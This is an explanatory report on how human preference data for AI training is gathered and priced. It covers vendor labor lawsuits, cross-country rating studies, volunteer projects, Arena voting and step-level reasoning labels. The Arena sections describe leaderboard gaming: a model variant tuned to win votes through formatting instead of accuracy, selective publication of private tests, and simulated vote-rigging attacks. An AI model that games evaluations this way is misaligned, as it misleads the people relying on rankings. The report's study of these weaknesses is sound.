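- **McKinney v. Scale AI.** Steve McKinney sued in December 2024, alleging that Outlier had promised $25 an hour and paid only a fraction. Scale, a subsidiary, the contracting firm HireArt and several executives agreed to pay $12.5 million over unpaid wages and expenses. They deny breaking the law and maintain that the workers were contractors. The court gave preliminary approval and scheduled a final hearing for October 30, but by November 17 the judge had not ruled, according to Infobae. Up to about $4.2 million would go to lawyers.
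- **White v. Mercor.** This suit in Texas alleges that Mercor sets contractors' rates, controls their hours, watches their screens and deducts hours before paying them. Mercor asked the court to send the case to individual arbitration. The court issued an order on the company's motions on November 12, but its text was not public four days later.
- **Agape v. Scale AI and HireArt.** Chloe Agape, who had worked for Scale as both a contractor and an employee, sued in May 2025. She alleges that workers received no pay beyond a task's time allotment. Scale told Gazetteer SF's *Scale AI gets hit with another labor lawsuit* that it works to pay people fairly and would defend itself against inaccurate claims. HireArt is also a party to the McKinney settlement.
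- **Cavalier v. Surge AI.** Los Angeles Times' *Surge AI is latest San Francisco startup accused of misclassifying its workers* (2025) covers this suit over unpaid training and time limits so short that workers lost pay. Surge did not respond to the newspaper. In October 2026, bianet still described the company as facing such claims.
- **Psychological harm at Scale.** A federal suit of January 2025 alleges that violent and sexual material left raters with post-traumatic stress. Scale told Inc.'s *Scale AI Sued For Subjecting Contract Workers to ‘Depraved’ Content* that such work is critical to safety and that it doesn't take projects that may include child sexual abuse material.
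- **US Department of Labor.** The department investigated Scale, HireArt and Upwork for possible violations of federal wage law, then dropped the inquiry in May 2025.
- **European privacy complaints.** In October 2026, the privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria. It alleges that up to 19 trackers record workers' keystrokes and mouse movements on Outlier. Scale called the claims unfounded and said that workers consent to its practices. It also said that they switch on the tool that records screen activity themselves.

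Contractors have brought at least seven further suits against Mercor over a data breach. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026) quotes Mercor as strongly disputing these "speculative claims". Morse's *AI Training Platform Misclassifies College Workers, Suit Says* (2026) reports that another suit, in July 2026, accused an AI training company of misclassifying thousands of college students and other workers.

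No court has yet decided the main question in any of these cases. The complaints contain only one side's allegations, and Scale settled without admitting wrongdoing. The dropped federal inquiry doesn't clear the companies either, since Gazetteer SF links the decision to drop it to the Trump administration's looser enforcement of the rules on contract work. If a court ruled that raters are employees, vendors would find it much harder to defend unpaid waiting and overruns, and labels would cost more.

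### Earlier low-wage outsourcing

Before developers looked for doctors and lawyers, vendors built much of the industry on very low-paid workers abroad. *Data Work and Platform Extractivism* (Posada, 2026) draws on interviews with 38 data workers, most of them in Venezuela. During the country's economic crisis, some earned as little as 50 cents an hour, according to Democracy Now!'s *Platform Extractivism* (2026). One of them, a former computer teacher, made just over $2 on his first day of labeling images of cars and streets. His best-paid task earned him $20 in a day, but it later disappeared.

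Scale's platform Remotasks ended its hourly program in Venezuela in 2021 and closed in Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan in March 2024. Scale first said it had given three weeks' notice, then admitted that Kenyan workers never received it. Sama, a vendor that had worked for OpenAI and Meta, is also closing and has told its creditors that it is selling off its assets, according to *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026).

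Much of this work involved images, so the wages aren't evidence of what raters earned for comparing answers. The contracts have changed less than the workforce. Posada found that Outlier's current clause on closing accounts appeared word for word in the Remotasks terms of 2021.

### What one comparison costs

Developers rarely publish the price of a label, but a hypothetical example shows what determines it. A rater earns $25 an hour and needs six minutes per comparison, which costs $2.50 in wages. Three raters judge each item, which brings wages to $7.50. If the vendor charges twice that amount to cover recruitment, management, checks and profit, the developer pays $15 per item, or $1.5 million for 100,000 items.

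Changing one assumption at a time gives very different totals:

| Assumption | Price per item | 100,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | $15 | $1.5 million |
| One rater per item | $5 | $500,000 |
| Four minutes instead of six | $10 | $1 million |
| Vendor charges 1.4 times the wage | $10.50 | $1.05 million |
| Developer keeps only 40% of the items | $37.50 per usable item | $3.75 million |
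| Specialists at $100 an hour, 20 minutes each | $200 | $20 million |

Cutting the time from six minutes to four saves half a million dollars, which helps explain why clients push for shorter time limits. Using one rater saves twice as much, but then the developer can't measure disagreement between raters. The specialist example costs 13 times as much as the original because the wage is higher and the reading takes longer.

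The multiplier of 1.4 is based on rough figures for Mercor. Mercor's payments of $4 million a day come to about $1.46 billion a year, and bianet put its annualized revenue at roughly $2 billion in June 2026, about 1.4 times as much. The revenue figure has no named source and is two months older than the payment figure, so the real multiplier could be quite different. Other vendors may also charge more.

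*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example of a smaller contract for preference data, which costs about $500,000 over six weeks. At the hypothetical rates, that would buy 100,000 single judgments, or about 33,000 items with three raters each. The work would take 10,000 hours, or about 42 people working full-time for the six weeks. OpenAI's InstructGPT team was about the same size.

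Usable data costs more than the contract price. If a team rejects a fifth of all items, each remaining one costs $18.75 instead of $15. Lambert writes that developers have probably wasted millions of dollars on data that never reached a finished model. Vendors often discount the first batches to attract customers. Lambert also reports that some vendors delivered what they had promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action. Default terms can also forbid the buyer to release the results openly, which may be one reason so little of this data is public.

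At $5 per judgment, the experiment on time limits would cost a vendor about $14,500, or 3% of Lambert's example contract. That would pay for two groups of about 1,450 judgments each, enough to detect a fall in accuracy from 84% to 80% by the usual statistical standards. The vendor would need more judgments if a few raters supplied most of them.

### What developers and vendors spend in total

The most widely repeated estimate is that each leading AI developer spends about $1 billion a year on training data made by people. Lu attributes it to a 2025 TIME investigation and gives no breakdown by company or type of work. mako's *מטא השקיעה בה מיליארדים*, an Israeli news report, cites Bloomberg as reporting that Scale, a data vendor, had revenue of about $870 million in 2024 and expected $2 billion in 2025. Scale made that forecast before OpenAI and Google reportedly stopped working with it, after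 Meta bought 49% of the company.

| Figure | Who stands behind it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| About $500,000 for six weeks | Lambert, as a typical smaller contract | Preference data |
| Over $4 million a day | Mercor's own statement | Payments to contractors for all kinds of work |
| About $2 billion a year in revenue at Mercor | bianet, without a named source | All of Mercor's sales, including what it passes on to contractors |
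| About $870 million in revenue at Scale in 2024 | Bloomberg, as cited by mako | All of Scale's business |
| About $1 billion a year per leading developer | TIME, as cited by Lu | All training data made by people |

Only the figure for Mercor's daily payments comes directly from the company concerned, and none of the figures comes from audited accounts. The rows can't be added together because they overlap. A developer's spending becomes a vendor's revenue, part of which becomes contractors' pay.

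Comparisons of answers probably make up a small part of the billion. At the hypothetical $5 each, all 1.4 million comparisons Meta collected for Llama 2 would cost about $7 million, or 0.7% of the billion. At ten times that price, they would cost about $71 million. Developers may collect far more comparisons now than Meta did in 2023, but the same budgets also pay for expert-written problems, model answers, corrections and the lists of criteria that Katya was writing. None of the published totals separates spending on comparisons from spending on this other work.

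## Studies across countries and languages

A developer that wants labels from beyond the English-speaking world can change who the raters are, the language they work in, or both. Suppose it translates American prompts into Hindi and has bilingual Californians judge the answers. The labels may help a model write better Hindi, but they reflect Californians' opinions of answers to American questions. Having people in Mumbai judge answers to the original English prompts would change the raters but not the language.

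Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited people from many countries to work in English. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, a team mostly at Meta, varied country and language together for a dataset called Community Alignment. Two projects from earlier sections, NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference and the Polish model family PLLuM, chose raters mainly for their language skills:

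| Project | Raters | Language of the answers | Source of the prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 people born in 75 countries | Almost all English | The raters |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 people in five countries | English, French, Italian, Portuguese, Hindi | The raters, plus translated prompts |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, multilingual part | People fluent in the language | 13 languages other than English | Chats that users had shared |
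| PLLuM | Project staff and outside contractors | Polish | Mostly the project's own writers |

### PRISM: many countries, one language

Kirk and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific in late 2023. For the UK and the United States, they used samples of at least 300 people, matched to census data on age, ethnicity and gender. Elsewhere, they ran 33 national studies with quotas, because Prolific's workforce is concentrated in Europe and North America. The task took 70 minutes on average and paid £9 an hour, for a total of about £15,750 across all participants.

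Participants first filled in a survey about their background, their values and how they wanted an AI model to behave. They then held six conversations, two of each type:

- **Unguided:** about anything they liked.
- **Values guided:** about something important to them, such as work, religion or family.
- **Controversy guided:** about something people in their community or country disagree on.

In the first turn, up to four of 21 models answered the participant, who scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The system stored the position as a number from 1 to 100 but didn't display it, so that earlier scores wouldn't influence later ones. The conversation then continued with the highest-scoring model, which gave two answers per turn. Afterwards, participants explained what they had liked and disliked. A pseudonymous ID links each score to the participant's survey answers,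 so researchers can group the data by age, religion or country.

Kirk and colleagues ranked the models by counting how often each one beat another, treating very close scores as ties. The ranking depended on who took part. Among participants in the United States, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places from its overall rank. A small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven in Africa. The ranking also depended on the subject. Zephyr, a small open model, did well on controversial topics but not in unguided conversations, and Claude 2 did the reverse.

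Some of these changes in ranking may be due to chance. When the researchers repeatedly drew random samples of 100 participants, the top ten models were hard to separate, so a regional subsample can rank them differently even if its members have the same preferences as everyone else.

In a second analysis, a small group chose one model for everyone. Groups of 10 picked a poorly liked model more often than groups of 100. Groups of 100 American men chose models that suited the population less well than those chosen by representative groups of 100. The choices of groups of 100 white Americans did slightly better than those of representative groups on the population's average score, but left non-white participants worse off. When the most popular model appeared among the opening answers, it was an American participant's first choice only 45% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from choosing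 randomly among four answers.

### Why ordinary sampling hides differences in values

People's choices can reveal a preference only if the answers differ in that respect. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people want a reply that draws on their faith, and others want a secular one. If all four answers are secular, the two groups' choices won't show this difference.

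To find out how often this happens, the researchers first surveyed 15,000 people, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or a wedding toast, and chose one of four answers. The researchers had selected two of these to express opposite values, a third to be balanced, and a fourth as Llama's default answer. Most sets tested one of two contrasts from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study:

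- traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, against secular ones;
- "survival" values, such as economic and physical security, against "self-expression", which includes tolerance and individual autonomy.

People's choices ranged widely between traditional and secular values, and between survival and self-expression. The 21 language models that the team tested in English almost always leaned towards secular values and self-expression. Four ordinary samples from a single model included at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time, and at least one survival answer 30% of the time. If each answer independently had the same chance of being traditional, that chance would be about 4%, and a rater would have to read 17 answers to have an even chance of seeing a traditional one. Raising the temperature didn't reliably produce a wider range of values, because it changes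 the wording more than the values.

Zhang and colleagues say the models match only 41% of human preferences. To get this figure, they took the lowest model score on each of the two contrasts and counted the people who scored at or above both. The figure describes how much of the human range the models cover, and doesn't mean that the other 59% of people dislike the answers.

### The remedy: write the answers together

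The researchers call their remedy negatively correlated sampling. Once one kind of answer is in the set, another of the same kind becomes less likely. For Community Alignment, it worked as follows:

1. The rater opens a conversation with a prepared prompt or one of their own.
2. Llama writes three answers in a single pass, under an instruction to represent diverse values. It writes each answer with the earlier ones in view, so it can avoid repeating them.
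3. The instruction also tells Llama to make each answer self-contained and leave out openings such as "From Y perspective", which would label the viewpoint.
4. The system adds Llama's default answer as a fourth option.
5. The rater picks a favorite by personal opinion alone, then writes the next message. From the second turn on, Llama writes all four answers together.

In tests of the method on the survey prompts, 60% of the sets of four answers included a traditional answer and 53% included a survival answer. Neither traditional nor survival values appeared in the instruction.

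The team then tested whether models could learn more from such sets. Using PRISM's prompts, it had GPT-4o simulate a rater with a fixed preference, such as always choosing the more traditional answer, and trained Llama models on the choices. GPT-4o then compared the trained model with the original, so a 50% win rate means no change. A small Llama trained with DPO won 49% of comparisons when the training answers were ordinary samples from one model, 56% when they were PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and 81% when they were written together.

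This is good evidence that the answers offered for comparison limit what a model can learn in training, but weaker evidence about people, who choose less consistently than a model applying one definition. The method also failed in one test, where the small Llama received ten examples of survival preferences in its instructions instead of being trained. It scored 43%, below the 49% it reached with PRISM's answers. Raters also still see only the kinds of diversity that Llama produces.

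The finished dataset has 233,319 comparisons, 66% of them in languages other than English. Each is a choice among four answers, which gives about 700,000 pairs in total. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can study how they disagree.

### Collecting in the raters' own language

For the multilingual part of HelpSteer3-Preference, NVIDIA hired a separate vendor, Translated, to find raters, who had to be fluent in the language they rated. The prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of chats that ChatGPT users had shared, so users had written them in those languages. Under the guidelines, raters had to penalize an answer in the wrong language.

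The mix of languages in *HelpSteer3-Preference* follows the ShareGPT collection. Chinese makes up 30% of the 8,063 multilingual samples, followed by Korean, French and Spanish at about 10% each. Japanese, German, Russian, Portuguese and Italian each make up 5% to 7%, and Vietnamese, Dutch, Polish and Indonesian just over 2% each. Indonesian therefore has only about 170 samples, and there are none for Hindi or Arabic. The dataset also doesn't separate simplified from traditional Chinese. A model may learn to write better Chinese from these labels, but researchers can't use them to tell whether preferences differ between Beijing and Taipei.

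PLLuM shows why a project might collect preference data in its own language rather than translate it. Its researchers first machine-translated English preference datasets into Polish and had large models correct the results. After human checks, they kept only about 5% of the examples, because meanings had shifted or the Polish sounded unnatural. A team of 33 people then wrote most of the prompts for a new Polish dataset, including questions about government services and Polish history, and localized some English prompts by hand.

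Raters scored the quality of the Polish as well as the content, which matters because a translated answer can be accurate and still read like a translation. Kocoń and colleagues sent controversial and harmful prompts only to specially trained raters at NASK, a Polish research institute. This protected the outside raters and brought in expertise, but a small group from one institution therefore judged the questions on which Poles are most likely to disagree.

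### Finding raters and translating guidelines

Even in large countries, Community Alignment's vendor struggled to recruit the intended mix of people. In India, 69% of the raters were men. Many people over 55 needed help by video call to use the software. France and Italy lack suitable official statistics on ethnicity, so the researchers used immigration status or nationality instead. A second wave of recruitment brought in more people from underrepresented groups, and the researchers selected 2,215 raters whose mix of ages, genders and ethnicities came close to the targets.

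The researchers could not balance the groups of raters by education. All raters had to read instructions and write their explanations in English, so that the vendor's managers could check them. This avoided translating the guidelines, but it excluded people who speak no English and favored the highly educated. In the French group, which was balanced on other traits, 48% had at least started a graduate degree. The volunteer project Aya recruited from a different pool, but vendors need raters who are available on schedule.

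Translating the guidelines can also change the meaning of a key term. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that even in one language, "helpful" can mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. If raters in one country mostly take it to mean informative and raters in another mostly take it to mean emotionally supportive, their labels will differ even if they want the same things from an assistant. Showing raters the same item twice won't reveal this, since each rater may apply their own meaning consistently. A developer has to ask raters how they understand the term, or test statistically whether the groups use it in the same way.

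### When a gap in scores isn't a gap in preference

Groups may also use the same scale differently. Suppose people in two countries score two answers from 1 to 100:

| | Answer A | Answer B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country 1 | 85 | 75 | 80 |
| Country 2 | 60 | 40 | 50 |

People in country 2 may give lower scores on average because they reserve scores above 70 for perfection, rather than because they are much less satisfied. Raters in both countries prefer A. The gap is larger in country 2, possibly because its raters spread their scores more widely, so it doesn't prove a stronger preference.

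A developer could subtract each person's average score to correct for differences in scale use, but this would also erase real dissatisfaction, such as low scores from raters in country 2 because the assistant writes clumsy sentences in their language. Adding a few reference answers of known quality helps to distinguish the two causes. If raters in country 2 also score an excellent reference answer 30 points lower than raters in country 1 do, scale use is the more likely explanation. The reference answers have to be equally good in both languages, which raises the translation problem again.

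Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that slider scores are hard to compare between people. Their model rankings largely avoid this problem because they compare scores from the same person, but it remains for the average ratings in their experiment on small groups.

Comparisons that record preference strength have a similar weakness. In HelpSteer3-Preference, the general, science and programming labels cluster around "better" for one response or the other, while the multilingual labels cluster around the middle of the scale. NVIDIA suggests that Scale AI may have trained its raters to judge more firmly than Translated did, or that the multilingual prompts may have been easier and produced more similar answers. The data can't show which explanation is right, and neither involves culture. A developer that trained with Meta's margin would still push the scores of Chinese or Korean answers less far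 apart than those of English answers.

### Differences between countries and between people

In the survey of 15,000 people, the distributions of preferences looked similar in all five countries, while people within each country differed widely. Zhang and colleagues hadn't assumed this, since the two contrasts come from research that found large differences between countries on subjects such as God, abortion and national pride. The new survey covered everyday chatbot requests, and its designers left some prompts untranslated because they didn't suit other cultures, so countries may well differ more on religion or politics.

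Some of the spread between individuals is probably noise. Each person saw about 14 prompts on the two contrasts, or seven for each if the split was even. Over seven prompts, someone who picked at random among the traditional, balanced and secular answers (scored 0, 0.5 and 1) would average below 0.3 or above 0.7 about a quarter of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues also found that some PRISM participants scored the same answer inconsistently. But random choices largely cancel out in an average of 3,000 people, so the similarity between countries is a more reliable result than the spread between individuals.

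People in PRISM who asked the same thing, such as "Does God exist?", also differed widely from one another. Background had some influence on the topics people chose. For example, Americans asked about abortion more often than participants from any other region. But most clusters of similar prompts came from participants who were at least as demographically mixed as a random draw would produce.

Modest differences between countries don't predict individuals' preferences well. If two countries' averages differ by 10 points and people within each have a standard deviation of 15, a randomly chosen person from the lower-scoring country scores higher than one from the other country about 32% of the time. Building a separate assistant for each country would therefore leave much of the disagreement unresolved.

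Language further complicates the comparison because models give different answers in different languages. Some models gave secular, self-expressive answers in English but shifted towards traditional and survival values in Hindi. If Hindi and English raters choose differently, it may be because they saw different answers.

### Which population should count

PRISM aimed to recruit participants in census proportions in two countries and in similar numbers from each region elsewhere. Community Alignment aimed to represent each country's users of generative AI, which leaves out people who might use an assistant if it suited them better. HelpSteer3-Preference gives each language roughly the share it had among people who shared their ChatGPT conversations.

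None of the studies can show which of these is right. Kirk and colleagues' result for white Americans shows that the choice matters, since the sample that was better on average was worse for a minority. They also question whether every preference deserves weight, for example when people want a humanlike assistant that may not be good for them.

A developer that pools data from several countries is still choosing how much weight each country gets. Suppose 60% of raters in one country prefer a faith-based reply to a grieving user, and 20% do in another. If the first country supplies 70% of the comparisons, the faith-based reply wins 48% of the time overall, and the reward model learns that the replies are nearly tied, which is true in neither country. If each country supplied half the comparisons, the faith-based reply would win 40% of the time.

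## Volunteer projects, public voting sites and consultations

PRISM and Community Alignment paid their participants and chose whom to invite. Instead of hiring raters, other projects ask for volunteers, let website visitors vote, or consult the public about the rules an assistant should follow. This costs less and opens the work to people outside AI companies, but the organizers have less control over who takes part and what they do.

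### OpenAssistant: volunteers write both sides

OpenAssistant set out to give researchers outside the large companies an open set of conversations and ratings. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 13,500 volunteers contributed 461,292 quality ratings and about 153,000 messages in 35 languages.

Volunteers wrote the assistant's replies as well as the user's messages. The project stored each conversation as a message tree, which starts with one prompt and branches whenever several people reply to the same message. Each person did one small task at a time, so a conversation could continue after someone left. Under the settings in the paper, a tree grew as follows:

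1. Three volunteers reviewed a new prompt for spam, rule violations and quality.
2. Others wrote up to two competing replies as the assistant, and each reply got three reviews.
3. Three volunteers ranked the competing replies.
4. Someone continued the conversation as the user, until the tree had about nine messages.

The software merged the rankings with Tideman's method, a voting rule. For each pair of replies, the method counts how many people ranked one above the other. It accepts the clearest majorities first and skips any that contradict those already accepted. If two people rank three replies A, B, C and one ranks them B, A, C, everyone puts C last and two of three put A above B, so the merged order is A, B, C.

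Anyone could join, but the guidelines told volunteers to prioritize accuracy and helpfulness in their rankings and to leave their own beliefs aside. Volunteers were to rank a reply of "I don't know" below a correct answer and above a wrong one.

Volunteers earned points, based partly on how others rated their contributions, and competed on leaderboards. A separate "Trollboard" showed moderators which volunteers had received the most negative labels and reports. The project banned people who pasted in ChatGPT's answers, and it searched for phrases such as "as a large language model", though Kilcher and colleagues acknowledge that some ChatGPT text probably got through.

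### Who volunteered, and what their data could train

In a survey of OpenAssistant's volunteers, 89.1% of respondents were male and the median age was 26. Only about 2% of the volunteers (270 people) replied, and the project had announced the survey on its own Discord chat server, so the figures mainly describe its most active members. Almost all respondents were glad to have taken part in the project, 62% found the tasks enjoyable, and 41% were contributing to a community project of this kind for the first time.

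A small number of people contributed a large share of the data, and many preferred the easiest work. Contributors wrote so many prompts that the project had to choose among them by lottery, and 78% of its conversation trees never got beyond the first message. Spanish became the second main language after well-known figures in the Spanish machine learning community publicized the project.

Kilcher and colleagues released the data under a permissive license and used it to train several models. They write that these consistently beat the models they started from. However, the average score they reported on standard tests rose from 72.3 to 74.0 for Falcon, an open model with 40 billion parameters, but stayed at 60.3 for the smaller Pythia.

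Adding RLHF improved some results and worsened others. The researchers suspect this was partly because they trained their reward model on rankings of human-written replies but used it to score a language model's replies. Volunteers can rank model-written replies just as well as human-written ones, so this weakness came from the project's design rather than its use of unpaid labor.

### Aya: demonstrations in 65 languages

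Cohere's research lab organized Aya to collect data in languages that are scarce in most datasets. According to *Aya Dataset* (2024), 2,997 collaborators from 119 countries produced 204,114 pairs of prompts and answers in 65 languages over eight months. *Aya Model* (2024) puts the number of countries at 110 and describes the initiative as year-long.

These pairs are demonstrations rather than comparisons. Fluent speakers wrote new examples or corrected existing ones, and the lab trained its multilingual Aya model on them.

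The average is about 3,100 pairs per language and 68 per person. Aya's organizers added 513 million pairs, about 2,500 times as many, by converting older datasets. They also released the annotation platform so that other communities could continue the work.

### Blind voting on Arena

Chatbot Arena began at the University of California, Berkeley in 2023 and was renamed Arena in January 2026. It collects judgments from people who want to use or compare AI models. A visitor types any prompt, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor picks a winner or declares a tie. The site then reveals the names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the reveal count towards the ranking.

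Arena applies the Bradley-Terry formula to whole models instead of single answers. On its chess-like scale, a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the votes between them.

The site releases some of its votes and conversations, which researchers have used to audit the ranking and simulate attacks on it. Developers can get more data than the site releases, because a company that runs its own model receives every prompt Arena sends to it. Arena also shares conversations with companies that test unreleased models (Arena, 2026).

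In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) tested how useful Arena data is for training. When they raised its share of a fixed amount of training data from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test based on Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. There was little benefit on other tasks.

The experiment trained the model to imitate examples, so it doesn't show what training on the votes would do. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, from LMArena (the site's name at the time), objects that ArenaHard has only 500 items and uses a language model as the judge. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and Arena, but that correlation might not hold for a model trained specifically on Arena data.

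### Style over accuracy

The version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta entered in the ranking in April 2025 differed from the one it released. The site's operators said Meta should have made clearer that it had customized this version "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). They published more than 2,000 of the votes and added the released version to the ranking. According to Surge AI, the customized model answered "what time is it?" with bullet points, bold text and emojis, without giving the time.

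Surge AI also checked 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them, giving examples in which voters preferred a false answer. Chance alone would produce about that rate, so the figure is strikingly high unless the sample favored disputed votes or included many ties. Surge AI sells data from hired raters, so it has a commercial interest in showing that public votes are poor.

Arena tries to correct for style by adding features such as length to its ranking formula. If long answers tend to win whichever model writes them, the formula attributes that advantage to length rather than to the model. The correction changes the ranking but not the votes, so a reward model trained on the raw votes would still learn to favor long answers.

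### The dispute over private tests

Companies can test several unreleased versions of a model on Arena under code names and publish the score of only the one they release. Singh and colleagues examined data on 243 models and concluded that this gives large developers an unfair advantage. LMArena disputed most of their findings:

| Question | Singh and colleagues | LMArena |
|---|---|---|
| Who could test privately? | Meta tested 27 versions before Llama 4, and academic labs tested none | Any developer could, under a policy published in March 2024 |
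| How much does picking the best version add? | 50 points with 20 versions in one passage, 100 points with 10 in another | About 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling towards zero as new votes arrive |
| Do identical models get different scores? | Two copies of one model scored 1052 and 1069, with four models in between | The margins of error overlap |
| How much data do open models get? | 8.9% for fully open models | 40.9% for all open models |

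The last disagreement is mostly about definitions. Singh and colleagues have a separate category for models whose weights are public but whose training data or code may not be. Adding that category's 29.7% brings their total to 38.6%.

Overlapping margins of error don't settle the third point, because a company that picks its best score is exploiting luck. Each copy had a margin of about 20 points. If that is the usual 95% margin, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 21 points too high on average, which corresponds to winning 53% of votes against an equal model. LMArena is right that this advantage fades, and it would halve once the winner had received as many new votes as it got during the test.

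New votes don't remove a lead that comes from a real difference in appeal. If one of the 27 versions uses more emojis and voters like emojis, it will stay ahead. LMArena says it is good that the site helps companies find their best models, but this assumes that voters reward the right qualities. Willison also objects that companies can hide the scores of all the versions they reject.

Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had models in the ranking and had complained that its models appeared too rarely. The site began selling evaluations to AI developers in September 2025.

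Arena has since changed some rules. Under its earlier policy (LMArena, 2025), it showed high-scoring models to voters more often. Under the April 2026 policy, public models typically have an equal chance of being shown, with exceptions for new and leading models. Arena now marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until the model receives enough new votes after release. Companies may still test many versions of a model and keep the other versions' scores private.

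### How few votes could move the ranking

People who want to promote a model can also vote dishonestly if they can recognize its answers. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimates that about a thousand votes could change the ranking if the site had no defenses. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) reports that hundreds of votes were enough.

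The second attack needs fewer votes because the attacker doesn't have to wait for the favored model to appear. If all 129 models are equally likely to be shown, each appears in only about 1.6% of pairs. But the Bradley-Terry formula links all the scores, so the attacker can also help the favored model by voting against its rivals in other pairs.

Both teams ran simulations, the second using 1.7 million past votes, so their results don't show that anyone has rigged the live ranking. The first team worked with the site's developers on defenses, including logins and tests to block bots. These make automated voting more expensive but can't stop a company's employees or fans from voting by hand.

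### Asking the public for rules

A consultation can ask people how an assistant should behave in general, so they can address situations that no pair of answers covers. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization, asked about 1,000 Americans to vote on proposed rules for an AI system and to add their own. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the project.

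The researchers selected rules with broad public support, then grouped and rewrote them by hand as a "constitution". Anthropic used it to train a model through Constitutional AI, a method in which a language model, rather than people, judges individual answers against written principles.

About half of the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Anthropic later took a principle on disability rights from this project and added it to the constitution for Claude 3, released in 2024.

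*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) reports that the model trained on the public's rules performed at least as well as the one trained on Anthropic's. It also warns that the method is a kind of majority rule. A principle that matters greatly to a small group can fail because most people don't share the concern. Good overall performance doesn't prove that the model follows the public's rules. *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet studied how closely models trained this way follow each principle.

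In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave and compared their views with its Model Spec. It reported that participants largely agreed with the Spec, and it changed some passages where they didn't. OpenAI decided which disagreements justified a change.

Coyne argues that even representatively selected raters have no authority unless the developer agrees to be bound by their decisions. Neither consultation included such an agreement.

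### What unpaid judgments cost

OpenAssistant's volunteers completed more than 625,000 tasks. If each task took three minutes, they worked about 31,000 hours, which would have cost roughly $780,000 at $25 an hour. A group without a large budget could hardly have paid for that labor, though the project still needed moderators, software and donated computing power.

Volunteers can also give clearer consent than people whose chat logs end up in a training set. OpenAssistant told contributors that their work would become public. Arena warns that it may share conversations with researchers and AI companies after removing identifying details, and advises visitors to leave out sensitive information. Someone who came for free access to a new model may pay less attention to these terms than someone who joined a project to create open data.

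Volunteers are rarely a cross-section of users, and a few of them can supply much of the data. If one Arena visitor in 100 casts 50 votes and the others cast one each, the heavy voters supply about a third of the total. A developer can limit the votes per person or give heavy users less weight, but neither step adds the views of people who never visit the site.

A developer can pay a vendor for 5,000 comparisons of answers to medical questions in Tagalog, but it cannot easily get such specific data from a voting site, where visitors ask whatever they want. Public votes are therefore more useful for finding out what visitors like than for filling known gaps in a model's training.

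### Which projects last

OpenAssistant ended in 2023, and Aya's dataset came from a fixed-term campaign. Their data remain available, but nobody is adding judgments of current models' answers. The two company consultations each collected views once.

Arena has lasted by selling AI developers and other companies detailed analyses of how their models perform, based on its visitors' votes. Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (2026) reports that annualized revenue from this service reached $100 million in June 2026. Investors valued the company at $3.1 billion that October, according to UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*.

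This income lets Arena keep giving visitors free access to new models, which encourages them to return and vote. It also makes the site dependent on companies whose products it ranks. Maginative's *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company* reported that when the project became a company in 2025, its founders promised the leaderboard would never favor any provider. Outsiders can check part of that promise using the published code and votes, but they cannot see the private test results, which Arena gives only to its customers and other developers.

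## Step-by-step correctness labels for reasoning

A vote on Arena applies to a whole answer. If an assistant makes a mistake in a ten-line solution to a mathematics problem, the vote doesn't show which line is wrong. Developers can instead collect step-level labels, which are judgments of whether each step in a chain of reasoning is correct.

Checking only the final answer is much cheaper, since a program can compare it with the known result. But a model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, give the example of a man who goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. Their model wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day", an explanation that would teach a student little, and then correctly concluded that he uses 12 in two days.

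### What each kind of label records

Suppose a model has to solve 3(x − 4) = x + 2. The right answer is x = 7, but the model makes a mistake in its second step:

| Step | What the model writes | Step-level judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | We need the x that makes both sides equal. | True, but no progress |
| 2 | Expanding the left side gives 3x − 4 = x + 2. | Wrong: it should be 3x − 12 |
| 3 | So 2x = 6. | Follows from step 2 |
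| 4 | So x = 3. | Follows from step 3 |

A label on the final answer records only that x = 3 is wrong, while step-level labels show that the mistake is in step 2. If the model had made a second mistake in step 3 and written 2x = 14, it would have reached the correct answer, x = 7, and a check of the final answer would have passed a solution with two errors.

The other steps are harder to label. Step 1 is correct but useless. Steps 3 and 4 apply algebra properly to a false equation, so a rater could defend labeling them either correct or incorrect. Many projects avoid that problem by asking raters to mark only the first error.

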